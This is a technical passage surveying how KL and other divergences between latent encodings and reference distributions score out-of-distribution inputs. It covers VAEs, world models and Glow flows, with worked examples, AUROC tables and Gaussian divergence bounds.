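A post-hoc prior is a new distribution fitted to a trained model's encodings of its training data, without changing the model. The simplest choice is another Gaussian. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) re-estimates only the prior's variance, using a random subset of the training data. *Latent-space metrics for Complex-Valued VAE out-of-distribution detection under radar clutter* (2025) fits a mean and covariances to the encodings of radar clutter, the background echoes that can obscure a target. Its detector raises an alarm when the KL divergence to that Gaussian exceeds a chosen percentile of the clutter scores.

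If the fitted Gaussian has mean m and variance v in a given dimension, the contribution of that dimension becomes

½ [(μ − m)²/v + σ²/v − 1 − ln(σ²/v)]

The formula takes as little computation as the original and reduces to the divergence to the standard prior when m = 0 and v = 1. The gain can be large when the training encodings are not centred on zero. Suppose they have an overall mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.5 in some dimension, and two new encodings have means of 0.5 and −0.5, each with standard deviation 0.1. Both score 1.93 nats against the standard prior, because it is symmetric about zero. Against the fitted Gaussian, the first scores 1.13 nats and the second 3.13.

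In the two-cluster example, though, this correction changes nothing, because the mixture already has mean 0 and variance 1. The fitted Gaussian is therefore the standard prior, and the encoding in the gap still gets the lowest score. Scoring that encoding correctly requires a reference distribution with more than one peak, or at least a more flexible shape than a Gaussian.

Li and colleagues fit such a reference with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. It predicts a Gaussian for each of the 200 latent variables in turn, based on those before it. The product of these Gaussians approximates the aggregated posterior and can represent clusters and dependencies that a distribution with independent dimensions can't. This method requires training and running a second network, but the original model doesn't have to change.

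They then substituted this reference for the prior in the ELBO. The resulting score still contains the reconstruction term, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing the prior within a likelihood-type score. It doesn't show how the KL term would do alone. The AUROC values are:

| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Original prior | Post-hoc prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.235 | 0.897 |
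| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.695 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.331 | 0.689 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.572 | 0.709 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.396 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.077 | 0.244 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The improvement is large for clothing against digits and for portraits against photographs. The AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.862 for upside-down clothing, but only from 0.495 to 0.537 for upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs. Turning an image upside down doesn't change the complexity of its pixels, so these improvements can't come from picking out simpler images.

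Detection of house numbers remains below chance for models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues plotted the latent variables and found that the house numbers partly overlapped with the CIFAR-10 photographs, perhaps because the two datasets share low-level features. Changing the reference cannot separate inputs whose encodings coincide, so the full *Resultant* score adds a correction for image complexity.

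Replacing the prior can shrink the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores, although Li and colleagues argue that it never should. If the replacement fits the aggregated posterior perfectly, the change in the gap equals the average of ln [q(z)/p(z)] over familiar encodings minus its average over unfamiliar ones. The gap grows if unfamiliar encodings tend to land where training encodings are sparse, but shrinks if they land in the most crowded part of latent space, in which case the original prior would have been the better reference.

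The same substitution can be made in a diffusion model, but each noise level has its own latent distribution and so needs its own fitted reference. The usual 1,000 levels would require 1,000 extra networks, so Li and colleagues used a model with ten levels. The AUROC rose from 0.115 to 0.809 for clothing against digits, and from 0.041 to 0.430 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, which is still below chance.

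### A prior reshaped before training

One can also choose a prior that makes the comparison easier and train the encoder to fit it. Kamoi and Kobayashi replace the standard Gaussian with a fixed mixture and, before training, assign each input to one component by its label or by automatic clustering. They trained VAEs on the trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST, then measured the average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits, where higher is better for detection. The average was 1,648 with a single-peaked prior and 2,822 with a two-peaked one.

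Topology can't be the whole reason, because a single-peaked model trained only on trousers has no two clusters to bridge, yet digits scored only 1,977 with that model and 1,578 with one trained only on sneakers. Kamoi and Kobayashi suggest that widely spaced components also push unfamiliar inputs out of the dense regions. However, someone has to choose the clusters beforehand, and they used small subsets of the data because the full sets would have needed too many clusters.

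Floto, Kremer and Nica (2021), in *The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders*, avoid clusters altogether. They multiply the standard Gaussian density by exp(τ‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the distance from the origin and τ is a number set in advance. Completing the square gives

p(z) ∝ exp(−½(‖z‖ − τ)²)

The density is now highest on a sphere of radius τ around the origin. In one dimension, the sphere is the two points τ and −τ, so the prior has two peaks with a gap between them, as the two-cluster example requires. In higher dimensions, the sphere is a connected shell over which the encodings can spread.

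To keep the mathematics manageable, Floto and colleagues fix the variance of every encoding at 1, so the encoder outputs only a mean μ. The KL divergence to the tilted prior is then

KL = ln Z − τ E‖z‖ + ½‖μ‖²

where Z makes the prior integrate to one and E‖z‖ is the average distance of draws from the origin. The last term pulls the mean inwards and the middle term pushes it outwards. They balance at a radius r*, which for ten dimensions and τ = 30 is 29.85. The exact value of E‖z‖ involves an infinite series, so training uses a simple upper bound, ½(‖μ‖ − r*)² plus a constant. The constant is above zero for any positive τ, because a Gaussian encoding can never match a shell. Every encoding therefore has a minimum rate, which rules out the kind of collapse in which it equals the prior.

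For detection, they draw one z from the encoding, compute ½(‖z‖ − r*)², and add the reconstruction error. Like a two-sided test, the latent term is high for encodings that are too close to the origin or too far from it. With r* = 29.85, a draw at the origin scores about 446 nats. With the standard prior and the same fixed variance, an encoding centred at the origin would score zero.

| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Standard prior | Tilted prior |
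|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.375 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | Single-colour images | 0.975 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.833 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.676 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.209 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-colour images | 0.015 | 0.000 |

The values are AUROC. Floto and colleagues report that their method performs best when the unfamiliar images are about as complex as the training images, as with CIFAR-10 against LSUN, and fails when they are much simpler. An autoencoder reconstructs simple images easily, so the reconstruction term may cause these failures, but the paper doesn't report the two terms separately. The method doesn't always fail on simpler images, since the largest gain in the table is on handwritten digits, which are simpler than clothing.

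Floto and colleagues scored about 32,000 images per second with this method on a desktop graphics card, compared with 2.5 for likelihood regret. But the model needs retraining, it reaches a lower log-likelihood bound than a standard VAE, and the width of an encoding no longer carries any information. The detection results also depend on τ, which is hard to choose without examples of unfamiliar inputs.

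The shell only partly removes the original mismatch. Its density is the same in every direction, so an encoding at the right radius scores well even if no training encoding lies on that side of the sphere. Its radius can also be slightly off. In the CIFAR-10 model with τ = 25, r* was 22.9, but draws for familiar images lay 24.9 from the origin on average. An unfamiliar image whose draw lay at r* would therefore get a lower latent score than a typical familiar image.

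### Predictions as the reference in sequential models

All of these references are the same for every input. In a model of sequences, such as video from a moving car, the reference can change at each step. A world model learns to predict how its surroundings develop, usually so that a robot or a game-playing program can plan. A common design is the recurrent state-space model, which *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses for driving. It keeps a summary hₜ of the past, computed from the previous summary, latent state and action. From hₜ alone it predicts a distribution over the next latent state, p(zₜ|hₜ). When the new observation xₜ arrives, the encoder produces q(zₜ|hₜ, xₜ). The score is

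Sₜ = KL(q(zₜ|hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|hₜ))

This divergence measures how much the observation changes the model's predicted latent state, which is a form of surprise. Training already penalises it, so it is the sequential version of the rate. A related measure, Bayesian surprise, is the divergence between the distributions before and after an observation. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which those distributions are over the model's parameters. They change less and less as data accumulate, so the measure can miss rare anomalies. The distribution over the latent state is computed afresh at each step, so it doesn't become fixed in this way.

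Suppose one latent variable tracks the position of a car ahead, and the model predicts a mean of 1.0 with standard deviation 0.2. An encoding with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.1 scores 0.44 nats against this prediction. If the car seems to have jumped, so that the encoding has mean −1.0 and the same standard deviation, the score is 50.3. Against a standard Gaussian, the two encodings would score 2.41 and 2.31, and the jump would go unnoticed because each position is ordinary on its own.

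The score depends on how confident the prediction is. With a predicted standard deviation of 2, the expected position scores 2.5 nats and the jump only 3.0. A persistent change can also gradually lose its effect on the score, because hₜ incorporates it and later predictions may account for it. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), a method for robots, addresses a similar problem by making its predictions under the robot's normal dynamics even when the latest estimate differs. It scores both the latent estimate and the prediction error by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the reference's spread.

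Setting a threshold is also harder, because the normal amount of surprise varies with the situation. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) replaces the fixed threshold with one computed at each step. It measures how far the latent state inferred from the history and the image diverges from two others, one inferred from the image alone and one from no input. The difference between these two divergences is the threshold for Sₜ. Early in training, the test flagged every observation in a simple grid world as novel, because the model could not yet predict anything. It flagged fewer as the model's predictions improved.

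## Which divergence is used and how it is computed

So far the score has mostly been the forward KL, KL(q(z|x) ‖ r(z)). A detector could use the reverse KL, the Bhattacharyya distance or the 2-Wasserstein distance instead. All four have a closed form when the encoding and the reference are both Gaussian. In one latent dimension, let the encoding have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference mean m and standard deviation s:

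| Measure | Formula | Symmetric | Unchanged by relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ½[(μ − m)²/s² + σ²/s² − 1 − ln(σ²/s²)] | No | Yes |
| Reverse KL | ½[(μ − m)²/σ² + s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)] | No | Yes |
| Bhattacharyya distance | ¼(μ − m)²/(σ² + s²) + ½ ln[(σ² + s²)/(2σs)] | Yes | Yes |
| 2-Wasserstein distance | √[(μ − m)² + (σ − s)²] | Yes | No |

The reverse KL, KL(r(z) ‖ q(z|x)), averages the log-ratio over draws from the reference instead of the encoding. The Bhattacharyya distance is −ln ∫ √(q(z|x) r(z)) dz, so it depends on how much the two densities overlap. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians, the optimal plan moves each point μ + σε to m + sε, where ε is a standard Gaussian draw. The mean square of that displacement is (μ − m)² + (σ − s)².

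With independent dimensions, the first three measures add up over dimensions, and so does the square of the Wasserstein distance.

None of the four has an upper limit. The squared Hellinger distance, which is one minus the overlap integral, never exceeds 1 because the overlap lies between 0 and 1. It ranks inputs in the same order as the Bhattacharyya distance, but rounding can produce ties. For example, suppose the latent space has 30 dimensions, the reference is a standard Gaussian, and the encodings have the same mean as the reference but a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension. The overlap is then about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. In single precision, one minus that number rounds to exactly 1, so the inputs all get the same score.

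The last column of the table concerns invertible relabellings of the latent space, such as a change of units in one dimension. The encoder and decoder can compensate for such a change, leaving the model of the data the same. Stretching the space rescales both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the log-ratio, so KL doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues cite a general result of this kind for a family of divergences that includes KL and the squared Hellinger distance. The Wasserstein distance is a length, so it changes with the units. Suppose one encoding is off by 1.5 in the first dimension, another is off by 2 in the second, and both otherwise match the reference. Doubling all values in the first dimension changes their Wasserstein distances from 1.5 and 2 to 3 and 2, reversing their order. A standard Gaussian prior fixes the scale of each dimension during training, but a learned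 reference doesn't.

### How the choice changes the ranking

The next table scores three encodings against a standard Gaussian reference:

| Encoding | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Bhattacharyya | 2-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mean 1.5, deviation 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| B: mean 0, deviation 0.1 | 1.81 | 47.2 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| C: mean 0, deviation 3 | 2.90 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 2.0 |

Forward KL ranks C as the strangest and A as the most ordinary. Reverse KL ranks B as the strangest by far and C as the most ordinary. The Bhattacharyya distance gives the same order as reverse KL, with much smaller gaps, and the Wasserstein distance ranks C as the strangest and B as the most ordinary.

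The forward KL is high when the encoding puts probability where the reference has little, as a shifted or very wide encoding does. The reverse KL is high when the encoding puts too little probability on parts of the reference. The reverse KL is therefore a doubtful score for a VAE, whose encodings of familiar inputs are normally much narrower than the prior. Halving B's standard deviation to 0.05 adds 0.69 nats to its forward KL but raises its reverse KL from 47.2 to 196.5. A familiar image with a very narrow encoding could therefore get the highest reverse KL score.

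The Bhattacharyya distance counts a lack of overlap equally whichever distribution is wider, and it increases only about half as much as the forward KL when an encoding narrows. The Wasserstein distance mostly reflects location. Even an encoding that shrinks to a single point at the centre of a standard Gaussian has a distance of only 1 from that Gaussian, whereas the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. Šmídl and colleagues trained with a Wasserstein-type penalty partly because it let them treat each encoding as a point.

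These disagreements all come from differences in the encodings' standard deviations, σ. If σ were the same for every input and dimension, all four measures would rank inputs by how far their means are from the centre of a standard Gaussian reference. If σ differed between dimensions but not between inputs, the forward KL would weight the mean's squared shift equally in every dimension, while the reverse KL would divide it by σ² and so give most weight to the dimensions that the encoder determines most precisely.

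### Mahalanobis distance

A simpler score ignores the encoding's width and uses the Mahalanobis distance, which in one dimension is d = |μ − m|/s. The forward KL contains it:

KL = ½d² + ½[σ²/s² − 1 − ln(σ²/s²)]

The bracket depends only on the width, so when all encodings share the same width, it is constant and the forward KL ranks inputs as d does. As that common width shrinks to zero, the bracket grows without bound, but the difference between two inputs' scores stays at half the difference between their squared Mahalanobis distances. The Wasserstein distance instead approaches √[(μ − m)² + s²], which ranks inputs by ordinary distance, without dividing by the reference's spread.

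Encoding A has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 from the standard Gaussian, and B and C both have a distance of 0. Discarding the widths is therefore harmless if they vary little or for reasons unrelated to familiarity, but it hurts detection if unfamiliar inputs mainly change how precise the encoding is.

### How far the two KL directions can differ

B's reverse KL is 26 times its forward KL. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, proved that for Gaussians this discrepancy has a limit. If KL(N₁ ‖ N₂) is at most ε, then

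KL(N₂ ‖ N₁) ≤ ½(1/u − 1 + ln u)

where u is the smaller solution of u − ln u = 1 + 2ε. For small ε the limit is roughly ε + 2ε^1.5. A forward KL of 0.01 therefore allows a reverse KL of at most 0.0115, a forward KL of 0.1 allows 0.16, and a forward KL of 1 already allows 7.6.

Two Gaussians reach the limit when their means agree and their variances differ in a single direction. B meets this condition, with u = 0.01, so no Gaussian with a forward KL of 1.81 has a larger reverse KL. The limit does not depend on the number of dimensions, because the worst case puts all the divergence into one dimension. When the divergence is spread over many dimensions, the forward and reverse KL are much closer. For example, if ten dimensions each contribute 0.1 nats to the forward KL, the total is 1 nat and the reverse KL is at most 1.6 nats.

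The theorem is of little use for the scores of individual inputs, which are often tens of nats. At 20.2 nats, the average rate in Hoffman and Johnson's 20-dimensional model, it allows a reverse KL as large as about 5 × 10¹⁷. It is more useful for two distributions that training has already brought close together, and Zhang and colleagues developed it to explain how flows behave on unfamiliar data.

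They also proved a relaxed triangle inequality. If KL(N₁ ‖ N₂) is at most ε₁ and KL(N₂ ‖ N₃) is at most ε₂, and both limits are small, then KL(N₁ ‖ N₃) is less than about 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) in any number of dimensions. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the exact maximum, which for small values is about ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂). If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.01 nats, KL(N₁ ‖ N₃) can reach 0.043. An ordinary triangle inequality would allow only 0.02, and the 2021 bound gives 0.097.

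The exact formula also covers large values, so it can show how a slightly wrong reference affects a score. If an encoding scores 20 nats against the correct Gaussian, its score can rise to 24.7 nats against another Gaussian only 0.01 nats away from the correct one. Only an encoding much wider than the reference can reach that value, but one with the same width as the reference and a large shift can still reach 24.3 nats. A threshold should therefore come from scores computed with the same reference that the detector will use.

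Neither result holds for arbitrary distributions. Suppose p is a standard Gaussian and q is a mixture that draws from p 99% of the time and from a Gaussian centred at 100 the rest of the time. Draws from p almost never land near 100, so KL(p ‖ q) is 0.01. But KL(q ‖ p) is 49.9, because 1% of draws from q land near 100, where p has practically no density. Moving the distant component further out increases KL(q ‖ p) without limit and leaves KL(p ‖ q) unchanged. A single Gaussian can't behave like this, because its mean and variance determine its tails.

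The triangle inequality fails in the same way. Let q′ be a copy of q in which the distant component has a weight of one in a million. Then KL(q ‖ q′) is 0.08 and KL(q′ ‖ p) is 0.005, but KL(q ‖ p) is still 49.9.

### When the reference is a mixture

These bounds don't apply to the aggregated posterior because it is a mixture, so the detector usually has to estimate the KL divergence from random draws (the Monte Carlo method). In single precision, the exponential factor of a Gaussian density rounds to zero about 15 standard deviations from the mean. If that happens for every component, ln r(z) becomes negative infinity and the score becomes infinite. Implementations avoid this by factoring the largest exponential out of the sum before taking the logarithm.

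The average of ln q(z|x) over the encoding is known exactly, so in principle only ln r(z) needs sampling. Using the exact average helps when the reference r is smooth, because it removes the sampling noise in ln q(z|x). In 30 dimensions that noise has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats per draw, which leaves an error of about 1 nat after 16 draws. But when a training input's encoding barely overlaps the others, r(z) is close to q(z|x)/n at every draw. The log-ratio is then almost constant, and replacing ln q(z|x) with its exact average would make the estimate noisier.

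Sampling isn't always necessary, because the KL divergence also has bounds with closed forms. For a mixture of Gaussians rᵢ with weights wᵢ,

−H(q) − ln Σ wᵢ ∫ q(z) rᵢ(z) dz ≤ KL(q ‖ r) ≤ −ln Σ wᵢ exp(−KL(q ‖ rᵢ))

Here q is the encoding and H(q) is its entropy. In the two-cluster example, the encoding in the gap has a true score of 3.1 nats and bounds of 2.4 and 5.1. The familiar encoding has a true score of 0.69 and bounds of 0.54 and 0.69. The two ranges don't overlap, so the bounds are enough to show that the encoding in the gap is less familiar. They are less decisive in high dimensions. When the encoding coincides with one component and overlaps no other, the lower bound is below the true score by 0.15 nats per dimension, or 4.6 nats in 30 dimensions.

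The reverse KL looks more convenient here because the logarithm of a Gaussian encoding is quadratic in z, so its average over the mixture depends only on the mixture's mean and covariance. The mixture's own entropy is the same for every input, so the reverse KL ranks inputs exactly as it would with a single Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. In the two-cluster example, it scores the encoding in the gap 5.1 nats lower than the familiar one, and replacing the mixture with that single Gaussian would not change the difference.

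Keeping only the largest term in the sum of the upper bound gives a simpler score, the divergence to the nearest stored encoding. For n training encodings,

KL(q ‖ r) ≤ minᵢ KL(q ‖ q(z|xᵢ)) + ln n

and the constant ln n doesn't affect the ranking. This takes one closed-form evaluation per stored encoding and no random draws. It also removes the penalty on rare groups. If the left cluster in the two-cluster example holds only 1% of the training inputs, an encoding at its centre now scores 0 and the one in the gap 5.1, which is the right order. The drawback is that one corrupted training image is enough to make everything near it look familiar.

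### Nearest encodings in brain scans and handwritten digits

Vasilev, Golkov and colleagues (2018), in *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, compared several of these scores on diffusion MRI scans, which record how water moves through tissue. The q-space of the title is the space of the scanner's measurement settings. Each voxel, a small block of the brain, had 46 measurements. They trained VAEs on voxels from 20 healthy volunteers, used six more volunteers for validation, and then looked for lesions in three patients with multiple sclerosis. Human raters had marked about 55,000 of the patients' more than 5 million brain voxels as lesions.

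Their second test used MNIST. They left one digit out of training, treated it as unfamiliar, and repeated this for all ten digits.

The latent scores were the rate, the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest training mean, the Bhattacharyya distance to the nearest training encoding, and the density of the aggregated posterior at the new encoding's mean. The baseline for the scans was the distance to the nearest healthy voxel in the raw measurements. All values are AUROC, and the last column is the average over the ten digits:

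| Score | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-measurement baseline | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.884 | – |
| Rate | 0.803 | 0.773 | 0.812 | 0.457 |
| Nearest mean | 0.893 | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.812 |
| Nearest encoding, Bhattacharyya | 0.888 | 0.835 | 0.893 | 0.810 |
| Aggregated-posterior density | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.880 | – |
| Reconstruction error | 0.857 | 0.841 | 0.882 | 0.659 |
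| Negative ELBO | 0.895 | 0.856 | 0.852 | – |

The rate performed worst of the scores in the table on every scan, and it did worse than chance on average for the digits. Its result was below 0.5 for six of the ten digits, including 0.144 for the digit 5 and 0.146 for the digit 1, so these unfamiliar digits usually had lower rates than the familiar ones. A two-sided threshold might have detected some of them, but the paper doesn't test one.

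Comparing with the nearest training inputs worked much better than using the rate. The Bhattacharyya distance was barely better than the plain distance between means, so the widths of the encodings added little on these data. The rate and the distance to the nearest mean differ in both reference and measure, so the table can't be used to separate the two effects, but a plausible main cause of the improvement is that the rate doesn't depend on where the training encodings lie.

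Detection of the digit 1 remained close to chance, at 0.528 by nearest mean and 0.480 by nearest encoding. Vasilev and colleagues suggest that the other digits contain similar strokes, so the model had in effect already learned it.

The lead over the raw-measurement baseline on the scans is small, and on the second scan both nearest-neighbour scores were slightly worse than the baseline. The figures may also be optimistic, because the researchers chose the network with the highest AUROC for each score. Computing AUROC requires lesion labels, and the paper describes no labelled patients other than the three in the test.

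## Models that map each input to a single latent point

A normalising flow maps each input x to a single latent vector, z = f(x). Treated as a distribution q(z|x), this point has infinite KL divergence from any smooth reference r(z), so the score S(x) = D(q(z|x), r(z)) would be infinite for every input. A detector can still measure the prior's density at z, but a standard Gaussian has the same density at all points equally far from the origin, so this density doesn't depend on the direction of z.

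In their 2020 paper on divergence guarantees, Zhang and colleagues showed that a score based only on the length of the latent vector is easy to defeat. They trained Glow on the clothing images of FashionMNIST, with a 768-dimensional standard Gaussian prior. They then took the latent vectors of unfamiliar images, rescaled them to √768 ≈ 27.7, the typical length of a sample from the prior, and decoded them. The decoded images were legible and much like the originals, so unfamiliar images can have latent vectors in the shell where the prior's samples lie.

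A single latent point has no spread, so comparing distributions requires a sample from another source. The sample can be the latent vectors of a group of inputs that presumably share an origin, or the many components of one latent vector. Detecting unfamiliar groups suits problems where the pattern across inputs matters more than any one input, and Zhang and colleagues mention particle physics, galaxy clusters and stealthy computer attacks.

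### Why distant data should stay distant

Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q that of the unfamiliar data and M the distribution that the flow generates. In latent space these become P′, Q′ and the prior N. The argument of Zhang and colleagues has four steps:

1. P and Q are far apart. This is an assumption, and a natural one if no image could belong to both datasets.
2. P′ and Q′ are equally far apart, because an invertible map preserves the divergence.
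3. P′ is close to N. This is the other assumption. Maximum-likelihood training minimises KL(P ‖ M), which equals KL(P′ ‖ N), so it holds if the flow is expressive enough and training succeeds.
4. Q′ is therefore far from N.

Step 2 generalises the earlier point that stretching the latent space doesn't change KL. The density of P at x equals the density of P′ at f(x) times |det J(x)|, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f. The same factor relates Q to Q′, so it cancels in the log-ratio.

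The same cancellation explains why the likelihood can fail when the divergence does not. The identity that Kim and Yoon use for the likelihood gap combines KL(Q ‖ M) with the entropies of the two datasets, and a low entropy of Q can outweigh the KL term. The latent divergence, KL(Q′ ‖ N), equals KL(Q ‖ M) without the added entropy terms.

Step 4 is immediate for any divergence that obeys the triangle inequality, since then

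D(Q′, N) ≥ D(P′, Q′) − D(P′, N)

The total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 1 for datasets that don't overlap. If training brings P′ within 0.1 of the prior, Q′ must be at least 0.9 from it.

KL divergence isn't symmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the argument needs an extra step. Zhang and colleagues ran a normality test on the latent vectors of 2,000 images from each dataset. For familiar images, the p-values were between 0.61 and 0.95, too high to reject normality, so they treated P′ as Gaussian. Under their bounds on the KL divergence between Gaussians, a small KL(P′ ‖ N) then implies a small KL(N ‖ P′). They therefore took P′ and N to be roughly the same distribution and concluded that KL(Q′ ‖ N) is about as large as KL(Q′ ‖ P′).

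If Q′ is also Gaussian, the relaxed triangle inequality can replace that last approximation. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the latent vectors of SVHN and CelebA images passed the normality test, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.14. With the flow trained on SVHN, the latent vectors of CIFAR-10 and CelebA images clearly failed it. Unfamiliar data with less pixel variance than the training data mostly passed. Passing is weak evidence of normality, because 2,000 points in 768 dimensions are too few to rule out many departures from it.

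Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Stability of KL Divergence under Gaussian Perturbations*, question whether one can safely ignore the flow's fitting error in this way, and they remove the need for a Gaussian Q′. They prove that if Q′ has finite variance, KL(Q′ ‖ N₁) is large and KL(N₁ ‖ N₂) is at most a small ε, then

KL(Q′ ‖ N₂) ≥ KL(Q′ ‖ N₁) − O(√ε)

for any Gaussians N₁ and N₂. Here N₁ stands for the familiar latent vectors and N₂ for the prior. A one-dimensional example shows where the square root comes from. Let N₁ be a standard Gaussian and shift its mean by 0.14 to get N₂, which makes ε = 0.01. A Gaussian Q′ of variance 1 centred at 10 is 50 nats from N₁ and 48.6 from N₂. The loss of 1.4 nats is about ten times the shift, and the shift is √(2ε). Pan and colleagues prove that no bound with a faster rate holds in general.

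P′ is still Gaussian, which seems to conflict with the idea that P and Q don't overlap. A Gaussian has some density everywhere, so if P′ were exactly Gaussian, P would give some density to every image, including images of house numbers.

One can do without the Gaussian assumption if the datasets really are disjoint. Let ε be KL(P′ ‖ N). The prior must then place at least e^(−ε) of its probability on the region that holds the familiar latent vectors, and at most 1 − e^(−ε) is left for the unfamiliar ones. Hence

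KL(Q′ ‖ N) ≥ −ln(1 − e^(−ε))

The bound is 4.6 nats at ε = 0.01, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.007 at ε = 5. A misfit of only 0.01 nats in each of 768 independent dimensions adds up to 7.7 nats, which makes the bound too small to be useful. The true divergence may be far larger, but for image models the claim that it is large rests more on experiments than on the theorem.

The argument also concerns distributions, so it doesn't apply to single inputs. Suppose Q′ puts all its probability on ten vectors already drawn from the prior. Its KL divergence from the prior is infinite, but each vector on its own is as ordinary as any other draw. Eleven draws from Q′ would have to include a repeat, which would show that they didn't come from the prior.

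Real unfamiliar data have a milder version of this property. In all their experiments, Zhang and colleagues found stronger correlations between latent dimensions for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, so the unfamiliar vectors gather around certain directions. A random draw from a 768-dimensional Gaussian almost never points close to a direction chosen in advance, because the cosine of the angle between the two has a standard deviation of 0.036. This would explain why Glow gives images of house numbers a high density but doesn't generate them.

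### The criterion for groups

To estimate KL(Q′ ‖ N) from a group, Zhang and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the group's latent vectors and use the closed form. If m is the mean of the vectors, S their covariance matrix and n the number of dimensions, the criterion is

½ (−ln |S| + tr S + mᵀm − n)

The trace tr S is the sum of the variances. The determinant |S| becomes small if the vectors are bunched together or strongly correlated. In two dimensions:

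| Group | Mean | Variances | Correlation | Criterion (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the prior | (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunken | (0, 0) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Spread out | (0, 0) | 4 and 4 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Correlated | (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Shifted | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

For the shrunken group, S = 0.25I, so |S| = 0.0625 and tr S = 0.5, and the criterion is ½(2.77 + 0.5 − 2) = 0.64. For the spread-out group, S = 4I, and the criterion is ½(−2.77 + 8 − 2) = 1.61. A one-sided threshold can therefore detect both groups, which is useful because unfamiliar data can be of either kind. Zhang and colleagues found that latent vectors tend to be less dispersed than those of familiar data when a dataset is simpler than the training data, and more dispersed when it is more varied.

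If the group isn't Gaussian, the criterion is a lower bound on the true divergence. KL(Q′ ‖ N) is the average of −ln N(z) over Q′ minus the entropy of Q′. The logarithm of a standard Gaussian density is quadratic in z, so that average depends only on the mean and covariance. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so replacing Q′ with the fitted Gaussian cannot raise the divergence. A high value therefore implies a high true divergence, as long as the group is big enough to estimate m and S.

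A low value of the criterion implies much less. The two-cluster mixture from the discussion of reference distributions has mean 0 and variance 1, so its value is zero even though its divergence from the standard Gaussian is 0.51 nats.

Small groups cause a worse problem. The covariance matrix of k vectors has rank at most k − 1, so for groups of five images in 768 dimensions, its determinant |S| is zero and the criterion is infinite for every group.

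### From groups of inputs to groups of dimensions

Zhang and colleagues get round this by splitting the divergence. For a latent distribution Q′ with marginals Q′ᵢ in the separate dimensions,

KL(Q′ ‖ N(0, I)) = KL(Q′ ‖ ∏ Q′ᵢ) + Σ KL(Q′ᵢ ‖ N(0, 1))

The first term on the right measures the dependence between dimensions and is zero if they are independent. The sum measures how far each dimension alone is from the standard Gaussian. In the table above, the correlated group's score of 0.83 nats comes entirely from the first term, and the other groups' scores come entirely from the sum.

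The same split applies to blocks of the latent vector. The total is the dependence between blocks plus the sum of each block's divergence from its own standard Gaussian, which includes any dependence inside the block. The detector keeps the block divergences and drops the dependence between blocks.

The last stage of Glow outputs 48 channels, each a 4 × 4 grid. Zhang and colleagues treat each channel as a 16-dimensional vector, pool the 48 vectors as if they were draws from one distribution, and compute the criterion with n = 16. One image now provides 48 vectors, enough for a covariance matrix of full rank, and five images provide 240.

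The paper also tests treating each of the 16 grid positions as a block of 48 numbers, which did worse, especially for small groups. Its explanation is that neighbouring positions correlate in a similar way in almost every channel of an unfamiliar image, so pooling the channels preserves the pattern. A simpler obstacle is that the covariance of 16 vectors in 48 dimensions is singular.

Because the criterion pools the channels, it responds only to what they have in common. If half of them had variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the pooled variance would be 1 and the criterion would not detect either deviation. Estimation noise also inflates the criterion for a single image. It averages about 1.8 nats instead of zero for a latent vector of independent standard Gaussian values, because 48 vectors are too few to estimate 16 means and 136 variances and covariances accurately. With ten images the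 average falls to about 0.16, so a threshold applies to only one group size.

The experiments also depart from the theorem by using only some of the latent values. An image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 latent values. Glow sets aside half of the remaining values after each of its first two stages, and the detector uses only the 768 from the last stage. The map preserves the divergence over the full set, but dropping values can reduce it and cannot increase it.

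### Results for groups and for single images

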